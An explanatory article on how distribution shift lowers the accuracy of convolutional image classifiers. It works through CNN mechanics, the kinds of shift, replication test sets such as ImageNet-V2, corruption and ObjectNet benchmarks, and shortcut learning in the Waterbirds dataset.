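# How distribution shift lowers the accuracy of convolutional networks, and why the failure is hard to see

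## What is distribution shift, and how does a convolutional network turn an image into a label?

Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on comes from a different process than the data it was trained on. This can happen when a classifier trained on scans from one hospital is installed in another, or when an animal recogniser is moved to cameras in a new forest. Accuracy often falls in such cases, but the fall is easy to miss because people usually measure accuracy on images from the same source as the training data.

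Much of the research on distribution shift concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image by sliding small learned filters over it in successive layers. Shift can cause errors at several steps between the pixels and the label, so it helps to follow one image through the network.

### From pixels to a label

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a family of small networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck. The smallest network has 20 layers of learned weights. Its input is a photograph stored as a 32×32 grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. The average training image is subtracted from these values before they enter the network. Suppose the photograph shows a cat.

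The first layer is a convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 3×3. At every position in the image the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products, a procedure that Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, lay out step by step. Take a single colour channel and a patch where a dark background gives way to the cat's bright ear, with an invented filter beside it:

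$$\text{patch}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&9\\1&2&9\\1&1&8\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{filter}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The left column contributes −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, the middle column 0, and the right column 9 + 9 + 8 = 26, so the response is 23. The same filter gives 0 on a patch of uniform brightness and −23 on the mirror image of this patch, so it detects vertical edges with the dark side on the left. In a real network, training sets the weights, and many filters can't be described this simply.

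For a colour image, each filter has a separate 3×3 grid of weights for each of the three channels, or 27 weights in total, and the network sums the three results. The first layer has sixteen filters. Each produces a 32×32 map of responses, also called a channel, and a border of zeros around the image keeps the maps from shrinking.

Next comes batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. It rescales each channel by a mean μ and a variance σ², then applies a learned scale γ and a learned offset β:

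$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\qquad y=\gamma\hat{x}+\beta$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (Wu and Johnson, 2021) explains that the network gets μ and σ² differently during and after training. During training, it computes them from the current batch of images, over all positions in the channel. After training, it uses stored values estimated from the training set, which may fit shifted images badly. If the stored mean is 3 and the stored variance is 100, with γ = 1 and β = 0, the response of 23 becomes 2.

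The network then applies an activation function, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(x, 0). ReLU leaves the 2 unchanged. The mirror-image edge, at −23, would be normalised to −2.6, which ReLU would turn into 0. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation.

Eighteen more convolutional layers follow, grouped in nine residual blocks of two. A block computes a correction F(x) to its input x and adds the two:

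$$y=F(x)+x$$

F consists of a convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, and a second convolution with its own normalisation. The block then adds its input x to the output of F and applies another ReLU. Very deep networks without this addition proved hard to train. Adding x makes training easier because the block can leave its input nearly unchanged by driving F towards zero.

At two points the network shrinks its maps by moving the filter two pixels at a time, a "stride" of 2. Dumoulin and Visin point out that this is the same as moving it one pixel at a time and throwing away every other result. For an input of width i, a filter of width k, a border of p zeros and a stride of s, the output width is

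$$o=\left\lfloor\frac{i+2p-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1$$

With i = 32, k = 3, p = 1 and s = 2, this gives 16, and repeating the calculation with i = 16 gives 8. The number of filters doubles each time, from 16 to 32 to 64, so the network produces more maps as their resolution falls. Each number in a late map depends on a large part of the photograph.

The result is 64 maps, each 8×8. Global average pooling replaces each map with its mean, which leaves 64 numbers and drops most of the information about where in the image a pattern occurred. The output of any layer is called a representation of the image, and its components are called features. These 64 numbers form the penultimate representation, h, which is the only input to the final classifier.

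The final classifier is linear. It multiplies h by a table of 10×64 weights and adds ten constants, z = Wh + b, to get one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If there were three classes with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the softmax confidence. The ten probabilities sum to one for any image, even a photograph of a teapot, which belongs to none of the classes (cat, dog, ship and so on).

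Training adjusts the filters, the scales and offsets, and the final classifier together, in many small steps, to raise the probability that the network assigns to the correct labels, using only the training images.

### Expected loss under two distributions

Write P for the distribution behind the training data, a probability law over pairs of an image x and a label y, and Q for the distribution behind the images that come later. For a classifier f, the expected loss under P is the probability of a wrong answer on a random draw from P:

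$$L_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. L_Q(f) has the same form with Q in place of P. End-to-end accuracy is the share of images that the whole network labels correctly. It equals one minus the loss, so it is always relative to a particular distribution, even when people quote it as a property of the network.

Nobody can compute L_P exactly, because P is available only through samples. The standard way to estimate it is to hold back some labelled images from training and count the errors on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, note that with 10,000 test images the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way. This is a good estimate of L_P, and more test images from P would make it more precise, but they would not help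 estimate L_Q.

Using a test score to predict accuracy on later images assumes that those images follow the training distribution. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) writes this assumption as P_test(X,Y) = P_train(X,Y) and says it rarely holds in practice. Recht and colleagues regard it as the basis of essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning. Randomly splitting one collection into training and test sets makes the assumption true for those two sets by construction. If a collection of wildlife photographs comes from 200 cameras, a random split puts pictures from the same cameras, with the same trees in the background, in both sets. The test score therefore may not predict accuracy on pictures from a 201st camera.

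When somebody does collect a second test set S′ from Q, its error can differ from the error on the original test set S for several reasons. Recht and colleagues separate them. Written as new error minus old, their identity is

$$L_{S'}-L_S=(L_{S'}-L_Q)+(L_Q-L_P)+(L_P-L_S)$$

The first bracket is sampling noise in the new set. The last bracket, called the adaptivity gap, can grow when researchers tune their models on the same test set for years, which makes L_S too low. Only the middle bracket, the distribution gap, measures the effect of the shift.

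### Kinds of shift

Without further assumptions, the distribution gap can be arbitrarily large. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case in which the images stay the same but every "cat" label becomes "dog" and vice versa. Inspecting the images could not reveal this change. Useful statements about shift therefore require assumptions about what can change, and the usual classification starts from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution, P(x,y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y).

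In covariate shift the images change and the labelling rule P(y|x) stays. The textbook's example is a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and then given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so a classifier that had captured the rule in full would need no change. A real network has approximated the rule only where it had training images. If P also covered the new images, just more thinly, one could correct for the difference by weighting:

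$$L_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\right]$$

Under this weighting, errors count for more on images that are common under Q and rare under P. This doesn't work for the cartoons, because their probability under P is zero and the weight would be infinite. Reweighting photographs also can't produce a drawing.

Label shift is a change in class frequencies, P(y), while the appearance of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call the medical version prevalence shift. Suppose skin lesions are diagnosed by biopsy, and a certain appearance is nine times as likely in a melanoma as in a benign mole. If half the training lesions are melanomas, the correct probability of melanoma for an image with that appearance is 90%. In a clinic where one lesion in a hundred is a melanoma, the odds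 are 9 to 99, so the correct probability for the same image is about 8%. A network that still applies its training odds in this clinic will raise many false alarms.

Changed subgroup proportions, or subpopulation shift, call for a finer division of the data. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, treats both distributions as mixtures of the same groups with different weights:

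$$P=\sum_g \alpha_g P_g,\qquad Q=\sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

In one of its datasets, the groups are satellite images from different regions of the world. The groups' weights can change the measured accuracy a good deal. Waterbirds, for example, has four groups, one for each pairing of a land bird or water bird with a land or water background. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 3,498 of its 4,795 training images are in the largest group and 56 are in the smallest. A network that got every image in the smallest group wrong and every other image right would have an accuracy of 98.8% under the training proportions, 75% under a Q with four equal groups, and zero on the smallest group. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

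Yang and colleagues also work out how a background gets into the prediction. They describe an image by its core features, which really do belong to the class, and an attribute a such as the background:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

If most water birds in the training data have water behind them, the middle factor exceeds one for "water bird" whenever there is water in the picture, which raises that label's probability. If later images mix birds and backgrounds evenly, the correct factor is one, but a network fitted to the old data still applies the old factor. The background has become a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in later data. The same formula distinguishes this from attribute imbalance, where some backgrounds are merely rare, and from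 class imbalance, which appears in the last factor. A group can also be missing from the training data (α_g = 0). *WILDS* calls that case domain generalisation, and its examples include new camera traps and tissue slides from a new hospital.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between image and label, P(y|x). Castro and colleagues describe health centres that use slightly different grading scales, so the same scan would get a different label in each. A better network doesn't solve this problem, because a classifier that receives only the scan has to give one answer, and if the centres disagree, that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

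Last, the later data may contain new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a perception system that learned to recognise cars by day and then encounters a bicycle. If the same system sees cars at night, it meets only covariate shift, because the class is unchanged. One can count its errors on those cars because the correct label is among the network's outputs. Since no output is correct for the bicycle, one can only test whether the system flags it as unknown, or whether its internal features set bicycles apart from other things.

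The literature names types of distribution shift inconsistently. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling* defines "semantic shift", its term for new classes, by P_test(Y) ≠ P_train(Y), the same inequality that elsewhere defines a change in the frequencies of familiar classes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) groups new classes and drawings of familiar dogs together under "feature shift". The terms are inconsistent partly because the categories overlap. As *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) observes, any change in P(Y) also changes P(X). "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) can mean new classes or a shift in familiar ones, and a result about OOD images is hard to interpret without knowing which is meant.

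Real shifts also rarely involve only one kind of change. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model developed on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men, then used on older men scanned with ordinary scanners. Image quality and anatomy change together, and the model may have learned to use image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

### Linear probes and end-to-end accuracy

End-to-end accuracy measures how often a network is right, but it doesn't locate the cause of the errors. The features may no longer separate cats from dogs, or they may still separate them while the final classifier's boundary is in the wrong place. Researchers use linear probes to distinguish these cases. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

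With the network's weights frozen, one runs labelled images through it and records the output h_k of layer k for each image. One then fits a new linear classifier, softmax(Wh_k + b), to predict the labels from those outputs, and tests it on images left out of the fitting. Early layers can have far too many outputs for this to be practical, in which case one can first average each channel over all positions.

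At the penultimate layer, the probe has the same form as the network's final classifier, so the two differ only in how their weights were fitted. In a made-up example with a single feature, cats in the training data have the value 1 and dogs the value 3, and the final classifier's threshold is 2. On shifted images every value rises by 2, which puts cats at 3 and dogs at 5. The network then labels every image a dog, and with equal numbers of each its accuracy is 50%. A probe fitted on shifted images puts the threshold at 4 and makes no errors.

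The probe was fitted using labels from the shifted data, which the network never had. A probe fitted on the original images and then applied to the shifted ones would have failed just as the network did. The probe's score therefore has to be interpreted in light of the data used to fit it. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) makes the general point that the meaning of a probe score depends partly on how the probe is fitted. A high score also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe found. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes probe accuracy as a measure of whether class structure is linearly accessible, separate from whether the full network uses it.

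Low probe scores also need careful interpretation. No layer can add information about the label that was missing from the pixels, so probes measure how conveniently the information is arranged. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as hexadecimal code, which keeps all the information but is useless to a person who needs to recognize the lion quickly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent, since a nonlinear probe might recover it. But a more powerful probe may learn the task by itself, in which case the score reflects the probe more than the layer.

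A probe can be trained to predict labels the network wasn't trained on, such as the scanner that took the image, the background, or classes absent from the training data. Probing for absent classes is called an unseen-class test. A network trained to tell cats from trucks may do so perfectly but give lions and tigers nearly the same features, because its training didn't reward separating them. It would have high end-to-end accuracy but do badly on the unseen-class test, and neither result would show how well it classifies a cat photographed at night.

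## How much accuracy do convolutional networks lose on shifted images?

Measuring a distribution gap requires collecting and labeling a second test set. In the mildest shift studied this way, researchers tried to copy an existing test set by choosing new images from the same source by the same rules. A network that has learned the task should score about as well on the copy as on the original.

### Copies of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

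In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new CIFAR-10 test set, known as CIFAR-10.1, to match the original. CIFAR-10 is a hand-cleaned subset of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that search engines returned for some 75,000 nouns. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact duplicate in Tiny Images, so the researchers could look up the noun behind each one. They needed to match these keywords because the class names don't show what kinds of objects each class mostly contains. For instance, the most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth_bomber".

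The researchers took the 25 most common keywords in each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. One author picked about 9,000 candidates from the unused images under those keywords, following the original labelling instructions, and a second author removed the unclear ones. They then drew about 2,000 of the remaining images in the same keyword proportions as CIFAR-10, and removed near-duplicates. They did not run any classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

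They then tested 30 models. The accuracy of VGG and ResNet networks, two widely used convolutional designs, fell from about 93% to about 85%. (The 20-layer network described earlier is a small ResNet.) A 110-layer ResNet fell from 93.5% to 85.2%, which more than doubled its error rate. The best model fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. Retuning the training settings recovered only about 0.6 points.

A year later Recht and colleagues repeated the exercise for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 24 times as many training images as CIFAR-10. They gathered candidate images from the photo site Flickr, which ImageNet's creators had also searched, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the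 share of workers who select it. The grids also contained some original test images, so the researchers could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in the old test set and choose ten new images per class to match it. These 10,000 images make up ImageNet-V2.

On this set, the accuracy of ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. PNASNet, the best model at the time, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

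### Why the scores fell

The identity given earlier splits such a fall into sampling noise, over-use of the old test set and a real difference between the distributions.

Sampling noise is much too small to explain these drops. On 10,000 images it rarely exceeds one point, and ResNet-152's accuracy fell by 11.3 points. CIFAR-10.1 has only 2,000 images, so the margin for the 110-layer ResNet is wider, at about 1.6 points, but that network's accuracy fell by 8.3 points.

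A more serious suspicion was that over-use of the old test sets had inflated the scores. If so, the newest models, which came out of the most tuning, should have improved least on the new images. But each point gained on the old test sets went with a gain of more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concede that over-use might still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, since this pattern would not rule that out.

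They concluded that the distribution gap was the likeliest cause, and they showed how little it takes to create one. They built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, and removed wrongly labelled images from each by hand. Only the rule for using the selection frequencies differed:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
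| Match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Accept any image at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changes accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a small network built to match it.

In the same experiment, the original test images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set in the first row should have been very slightly easier than the original. Instead, it was the hardest of the three sets.

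### The objection from noisy selection

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the puzzle to noise in the selection frequencies, which were based on only about ten workers per image. They compare the procedure to matching two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and the other fair. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one in a thousand of the fair coins will land heads every time. Keeping only those gives a pile with the same record as the rigged one, but its coins are still fair, and ten more flips would show it.

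Many of the Flickr candidates were unclear or poor examples of their class, and some of those got a high score by luck. The original ImageNet images had already passed a screening, so an original image with the same score was more likely to be a clear, good example of its class.

In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues assume that the true selection frequencies s follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If α and β set the shape of the Flickr distribution and n workers rate each image, the matched set has the distribution

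$$p_{\text{V2}}(s)=\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the two weights are 10/14 and 4/14. The supposedly matched set then has the same mix of selection frequencies as a set with 29% of its images drawn directly from the unfiltered pool. Adding workers reduces that share, but no finite number of workers brings it to zero.

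New measurements were consistent with the model. When 40 workers rated each image, with old and new pictures mixed in the same grids, the original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%. The new images had previously scored slightly higher than the originals, but now scored more than four points lower. Engstrom and colleagues also reran the original matching with five workers per image instead of ten, and the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was causing it.

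They then reweighted the ImageNet-V2 images to match the selection frequencies of the originals. Using the 40-worker scores directly cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those scores still contain some noise, which causes a weaker version of the same bias. A standard statistical correction for this bias reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a fuller model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points either way. Some of the remaining drop may also be bias, because two groups of workers approved the original images, one when ImageNet was built and one during the replication, while only the second group had to approve the new images.

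The correction doesn't change ResNet-152's 67% accuracy on ImageNet-V2, and a shift towards less clear examples is still a shift. But that shift explains most of the drop, so ImageNet-V2 is poor evidence that networks fail on images just like those in the original test set. The objection concerns the matching step for ImageNet, which CIFAR-10.1 did not use. Recht and colleagues also compared human accuracy on the images that were hardest for models in the old and new CIFAR-10 test sets, and the averages did not differ significantly.

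### Corruptions, odd poses, drawings and new hospitals

Other test sets change the images on purpose. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary ImageNet test images corrupted in fifteen ways, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. The photographs and labels are otherwise unchanged, so any extra errors must come from the corruption.

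Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet. If E is the error rate of network f on corruption c at severity s, the Corruption Error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average of a network's errors on the fifteen corruptions, each taken as a percentage of AlexNet's error on the same corruption. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7. It did best on changes of brightness, at 57, and worst on a blur that imitates frosted glass, at 89.

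This score can improve without the network getting any better at handling corruption. Suppose AlexNet's error rates at the five fog severities add up to 400 percentage points and a newer network's add up to 300, for a Corruption Error of 75. Suppose also that AlexNet gets 44% of clean images wrong and the newer network 24%. Subtracting the clean error at each severity leaves 400 − 220 = 180 points for AlexNet and 300 − 120 = 180 for the newer network, so fog raised both networks' error rates by the same amount. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative version of the score that makes this subtraction, and they found negligible change in it between AlexNet and the ResNets. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images.

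Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, varied the pose and surroundings of objects, which corruption leaves unchanged. They paid people to photograph household objects at home. A phone app randomly assigned each picture one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, and showed the outline of a box on the screen to help people line up the object. The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, of which 50,000 passed checking. These cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

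On those 113 classes, six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152 got 29% right. Seven human annotators, asked which objects were present, reached around 95%. Refitting the last layer of ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet pictures per class raised its accuracy only to 50%.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the randomised rooms, rotations and viewpoints. They report gaps between the best and worst conditions of 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. These gaps are probably too large, because the researchers ranked the conditions separately within each class before averaging, and a class has only about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. With so few pictures, chance alone would produce a gap of about ten points between the best and worst of four equally easy rooms.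 This ranking does not affect the overall drop in accuracy.

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) also disputes the overall figure. Many of the pictures show several objects, and the networks received the whole scene instead of a crop around the object to be named, so the paper argues that part of the loss comes from having to find the object first. Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden, with many backgrounds not particularly cluttered. Both descriptions can be true of a set this large, but the objection is a reason not to attribute the whole 40 to 45 point loss to pose and background.

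Two more test sets cover 200 ImageNet classes each. ImageNet-R consists of 30,000 artworks, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. Workers labelling ImageNet were told to avoid drawings and paintings, so a network trained only on ImageNet has seen very few. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images, which *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as natural examples on which standard ImageNet models fail. A low score on ImageNet-A is therefore partly a result of how the images were chosen, and it doesn't measure how often such images occur in practice.

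Camelyon17, the *WILDS* dataset of tissue slides from new hospitals, tests whether a model can tell if a small patch of tissue contains cancer that has spread. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) used it to compare the standard ConvNeXt, a convolutional network design from 2022, with a version whose features turn with the image when it is rotated by 90 degrees. This suits tissue, which has no right way up. After training on PCam, another set of tissue patches, the second version scored 2.25 points higher overall on Camelyon17. It led on nine of ten slides, by as much as 8.81 points.

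These numbers compare two networks on the same slides, so they don't measure how much accuracy either lost when the hospital changed. They show that the benefit of a design can vary a lot from slide to slide, which an overall score hides. On ImageNet-V2, however, a pretrained standard ConvNeXt was 4.45 points ahead of the rotating version.

### Networks of 2025 and 2026

Most of the losses above were measured on networks from 2012 to 2018. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let each patch draw on information from all the others, are now also widely used. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for both kinds of network on the same tests. Its main model is a transformer with nearly seven billion learned weights, trained on about 1.7 billion web images without labels. The researchers then trained smaller networks, some of them transformers and some of them convolutional networks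 called ConvNeXts, to reproduce its outputs, a procedure called distillation. They also tested the original ConvNeXts, which were trained on the labels of ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "ImageNet" means the ordinary test images with cleaned-up labels. The original ConvNeXts received images 256 pixels wide, which gave them better results than the other size tested. The other models received images 512 pixels wide.

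| Network | Weights | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, original | 89 million | 89.3 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, distilled | 89 million | 89.2 | 78.2 | 61.3 |
| Transformer ViT-B, distilled | 86 million | 89.3 | 76.7 | 64.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L, original | 198 million | 89.6 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, distilled | 198 million | 89.4 | 82.4 | 65.2 |
| Transformer ViT-L, distilled | 300 million | 90.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 |

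All six networks are within one point of each other on ordinary images, but their accuracies on ImageNet-R span 31 points. For ConvNeXt-L, the gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-R accuracy is 31 points in the original network and 7 after distillation. The two datasets have different class lists, so these gaps measure the loss only roughly, but that can't explain such a large change. The architecture is the same in both cases, so the change must come from the training.

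It is less clear that the distilled network copes better with unfamiliar styles. Its teacher was trained on 1.7 billion web images, which almost certainly include many cartoons and paintings, so ImageNet-R may hardly be shifted data for the distilled network.

Accuracy on ObjectNet has been harder to improve. The same difference for ConvNeXt-L fell from 35 points to 24, and some of that reduction comes from the larger images. When both versions used 256-pixel images, distillation raised the ObjectNet score by only 4.3 points, from 55.0% to 59.3%, while it raised the ImageNet-R score by 23 points.

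It is hard to tell from these results whether convolution itself is a handicap. At about 90 million weights, the distilled ConvNeXt is 1.5 points ahead of the transformer on ImageNet-R and 2.8 behind on ObjectNet. The larger transformer is well ahead on both, but it has 1.5 times as many weights as its ConvNeXt counterpart and needs nearly five times the computation per image. Accuracy on shifted data also varies among transformers. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested 3,000 transformer designs on eight shifted datasets. Among designs whose ordinary accuracy spanned 1.39 points on average, accuracy on shifted data spanned 3.8 points on average and 11.85 at most. A gap of two or three points between one ConvNeXt and one transformer could easily come from design details unrelated to convolution.

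Convolutional networks outside the ConvNeXt family can still lose much of their accuracy on shifted images. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) describes networks that use polynomial operations in place of activation functions such as ReLU. A convolutional version with 40 million weights scored 52.0% on ImageNet-R and 42.8% on ImageNet-A. ConvFormer-B36, a more conventional convolutional network with 100 million weights, scored 51.1% and 40.1%. On ImageNet-R, both scored about 26 points below the distilled ConvNeXt-B.

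Progress is clearer on corrupted images. A 57-million-weight network from the same polynomial family has a mean corruption error of 42.5, compared with 76.7 for ResNet-50 in 2019. This is nearly the same as the 42.6 of CAFormer-B36, a larger network that combines convolution with the transformer's attention mechanism. The main DINOv3 transformer reaches 19.6, but it is more than a hundred times the size of the polynomial network.

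That transformer also scored 86.9% on ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because earlier models failed on them. On ImageNet-V2, its accuracy fell from 88.4% to 81.4%, a loss of 7 points compared with 10.7 for PNASNet. The images in ImageNet-V2 are harder than its makers intended, so the loss is unlikely to reach zero. Models have more room to improve on ObjectNet, where the best score in the *DINOv3* comparison is 80.2%, from a transformer called PEcore. The best ConvNeXt scored 15 points lower.

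## Which image cues do networks learn that stop working on new data?

A network trained on labelled photographs can learn to use anything that helps predict the label, including the background, surface patterns and marks left by the equipment. Some of these cues, called shortcuts, no longer match the label in later data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call relying on them shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

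One of their examples is a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but when position no longer matched shape it did no better than guessing. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data showed that shape was the intended cue. (This network was fully connected. The design of a convolutional network prevents this particular shortcut, though not the others below.)

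One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. The share of patients with pneumonia differs between hospitals, so the classifier could predict fairly well without much information about the lungs.

### How a shortcut forms in Waterbirds

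Waterbirds, the bird dataset introduced earlier, is useful for studying shortcuts because its makers controlled how often each background appears. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs along their outlines and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They used oceans and lakes for water, and bamboo and broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, about 95% of each kind of bird is on the matching background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts:

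| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water bird | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, and 642 pictures show water birds on land. Sagawa and colleagues still report an average accuracy for the training distribution by weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set.

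A network can lower its training loss by using any cue that predicts the label, and the background does so for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. A classifier that used only the background would therefore have an average accuracy of 95.0%, but 0% in both mismatched groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on other photographs. After one pass through the training set, its accuracy was close to that of a background-only classifier, at 93.8% on average and 6.7% in its worst group.

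Once the background gives the right answer for most images, those images have little further effect on the weights. The usual training loss for an image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Its derivative with respect to the correct class's score z is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z}=-(1-p)$$

During training, an image whose correct class gets a probability of 0.5 pushes that class's score up fifty times as hard as an image at 0.99. If the network already classifies a picture of a duck on a lake confidently from the water, training does little to make it use the duck itself.

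Much of the remaining pressure to use the bird rather than the background comes from the 240 images where the two don't match, and a large network can memorise those. After 300 passes through the training data, the ResNet-50 labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 water birds on land. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues put a much stronger penalty on large weights, the network could no longer memorise all the mismatched images. Its worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, while its average test accuracy was still 95.7%.

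Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group test accuracy to 84.6% by training another ResNet-50, with the strong penalty still in place, to minimise its loss on whichever group was doing worst. This method requires knowing the background of every training image. The network that scored low after ordinary training may still have learned useful features of birds but given the background too much weight. Retraining only its final classifier is one way to test this.

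### Why the easy cue wins

The background matches the label in 95% of the training images, and the bird itself matches it in nearly all of them. A statistically ideal classifier would therefore rely mostly on the bird. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain why networks depart from this by distinguishing two properties of a cue. Its predictivity is how often it indicates the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

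In experiments on artificial data, networks could use two cues to classify each example. The core cue was right 90% of the time. The shortcut was right less often, but multiplying it by a constant made it more available to the networks. With enough amplification, the networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. This bias toward the shortcut was larger in deeper networks and small in networks without a nonlinear activation function.

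Hermann and colleagues also derive the preference mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden ReLU layer. Let a be the amplification of a cue and μ the distance of its class averages from zero before amplification. The network's output is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product aμ. The value of μ follows from the predictivity ρ:

$$\rho=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right)$$

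A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. In this theory, the network relies more on the 85% cue once its amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the 90% cue. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the preference, so 1.24 is not a threshold to expect in practice. The experiments on network depth used cues with the same two accuracies and an amplification ratio of 64.

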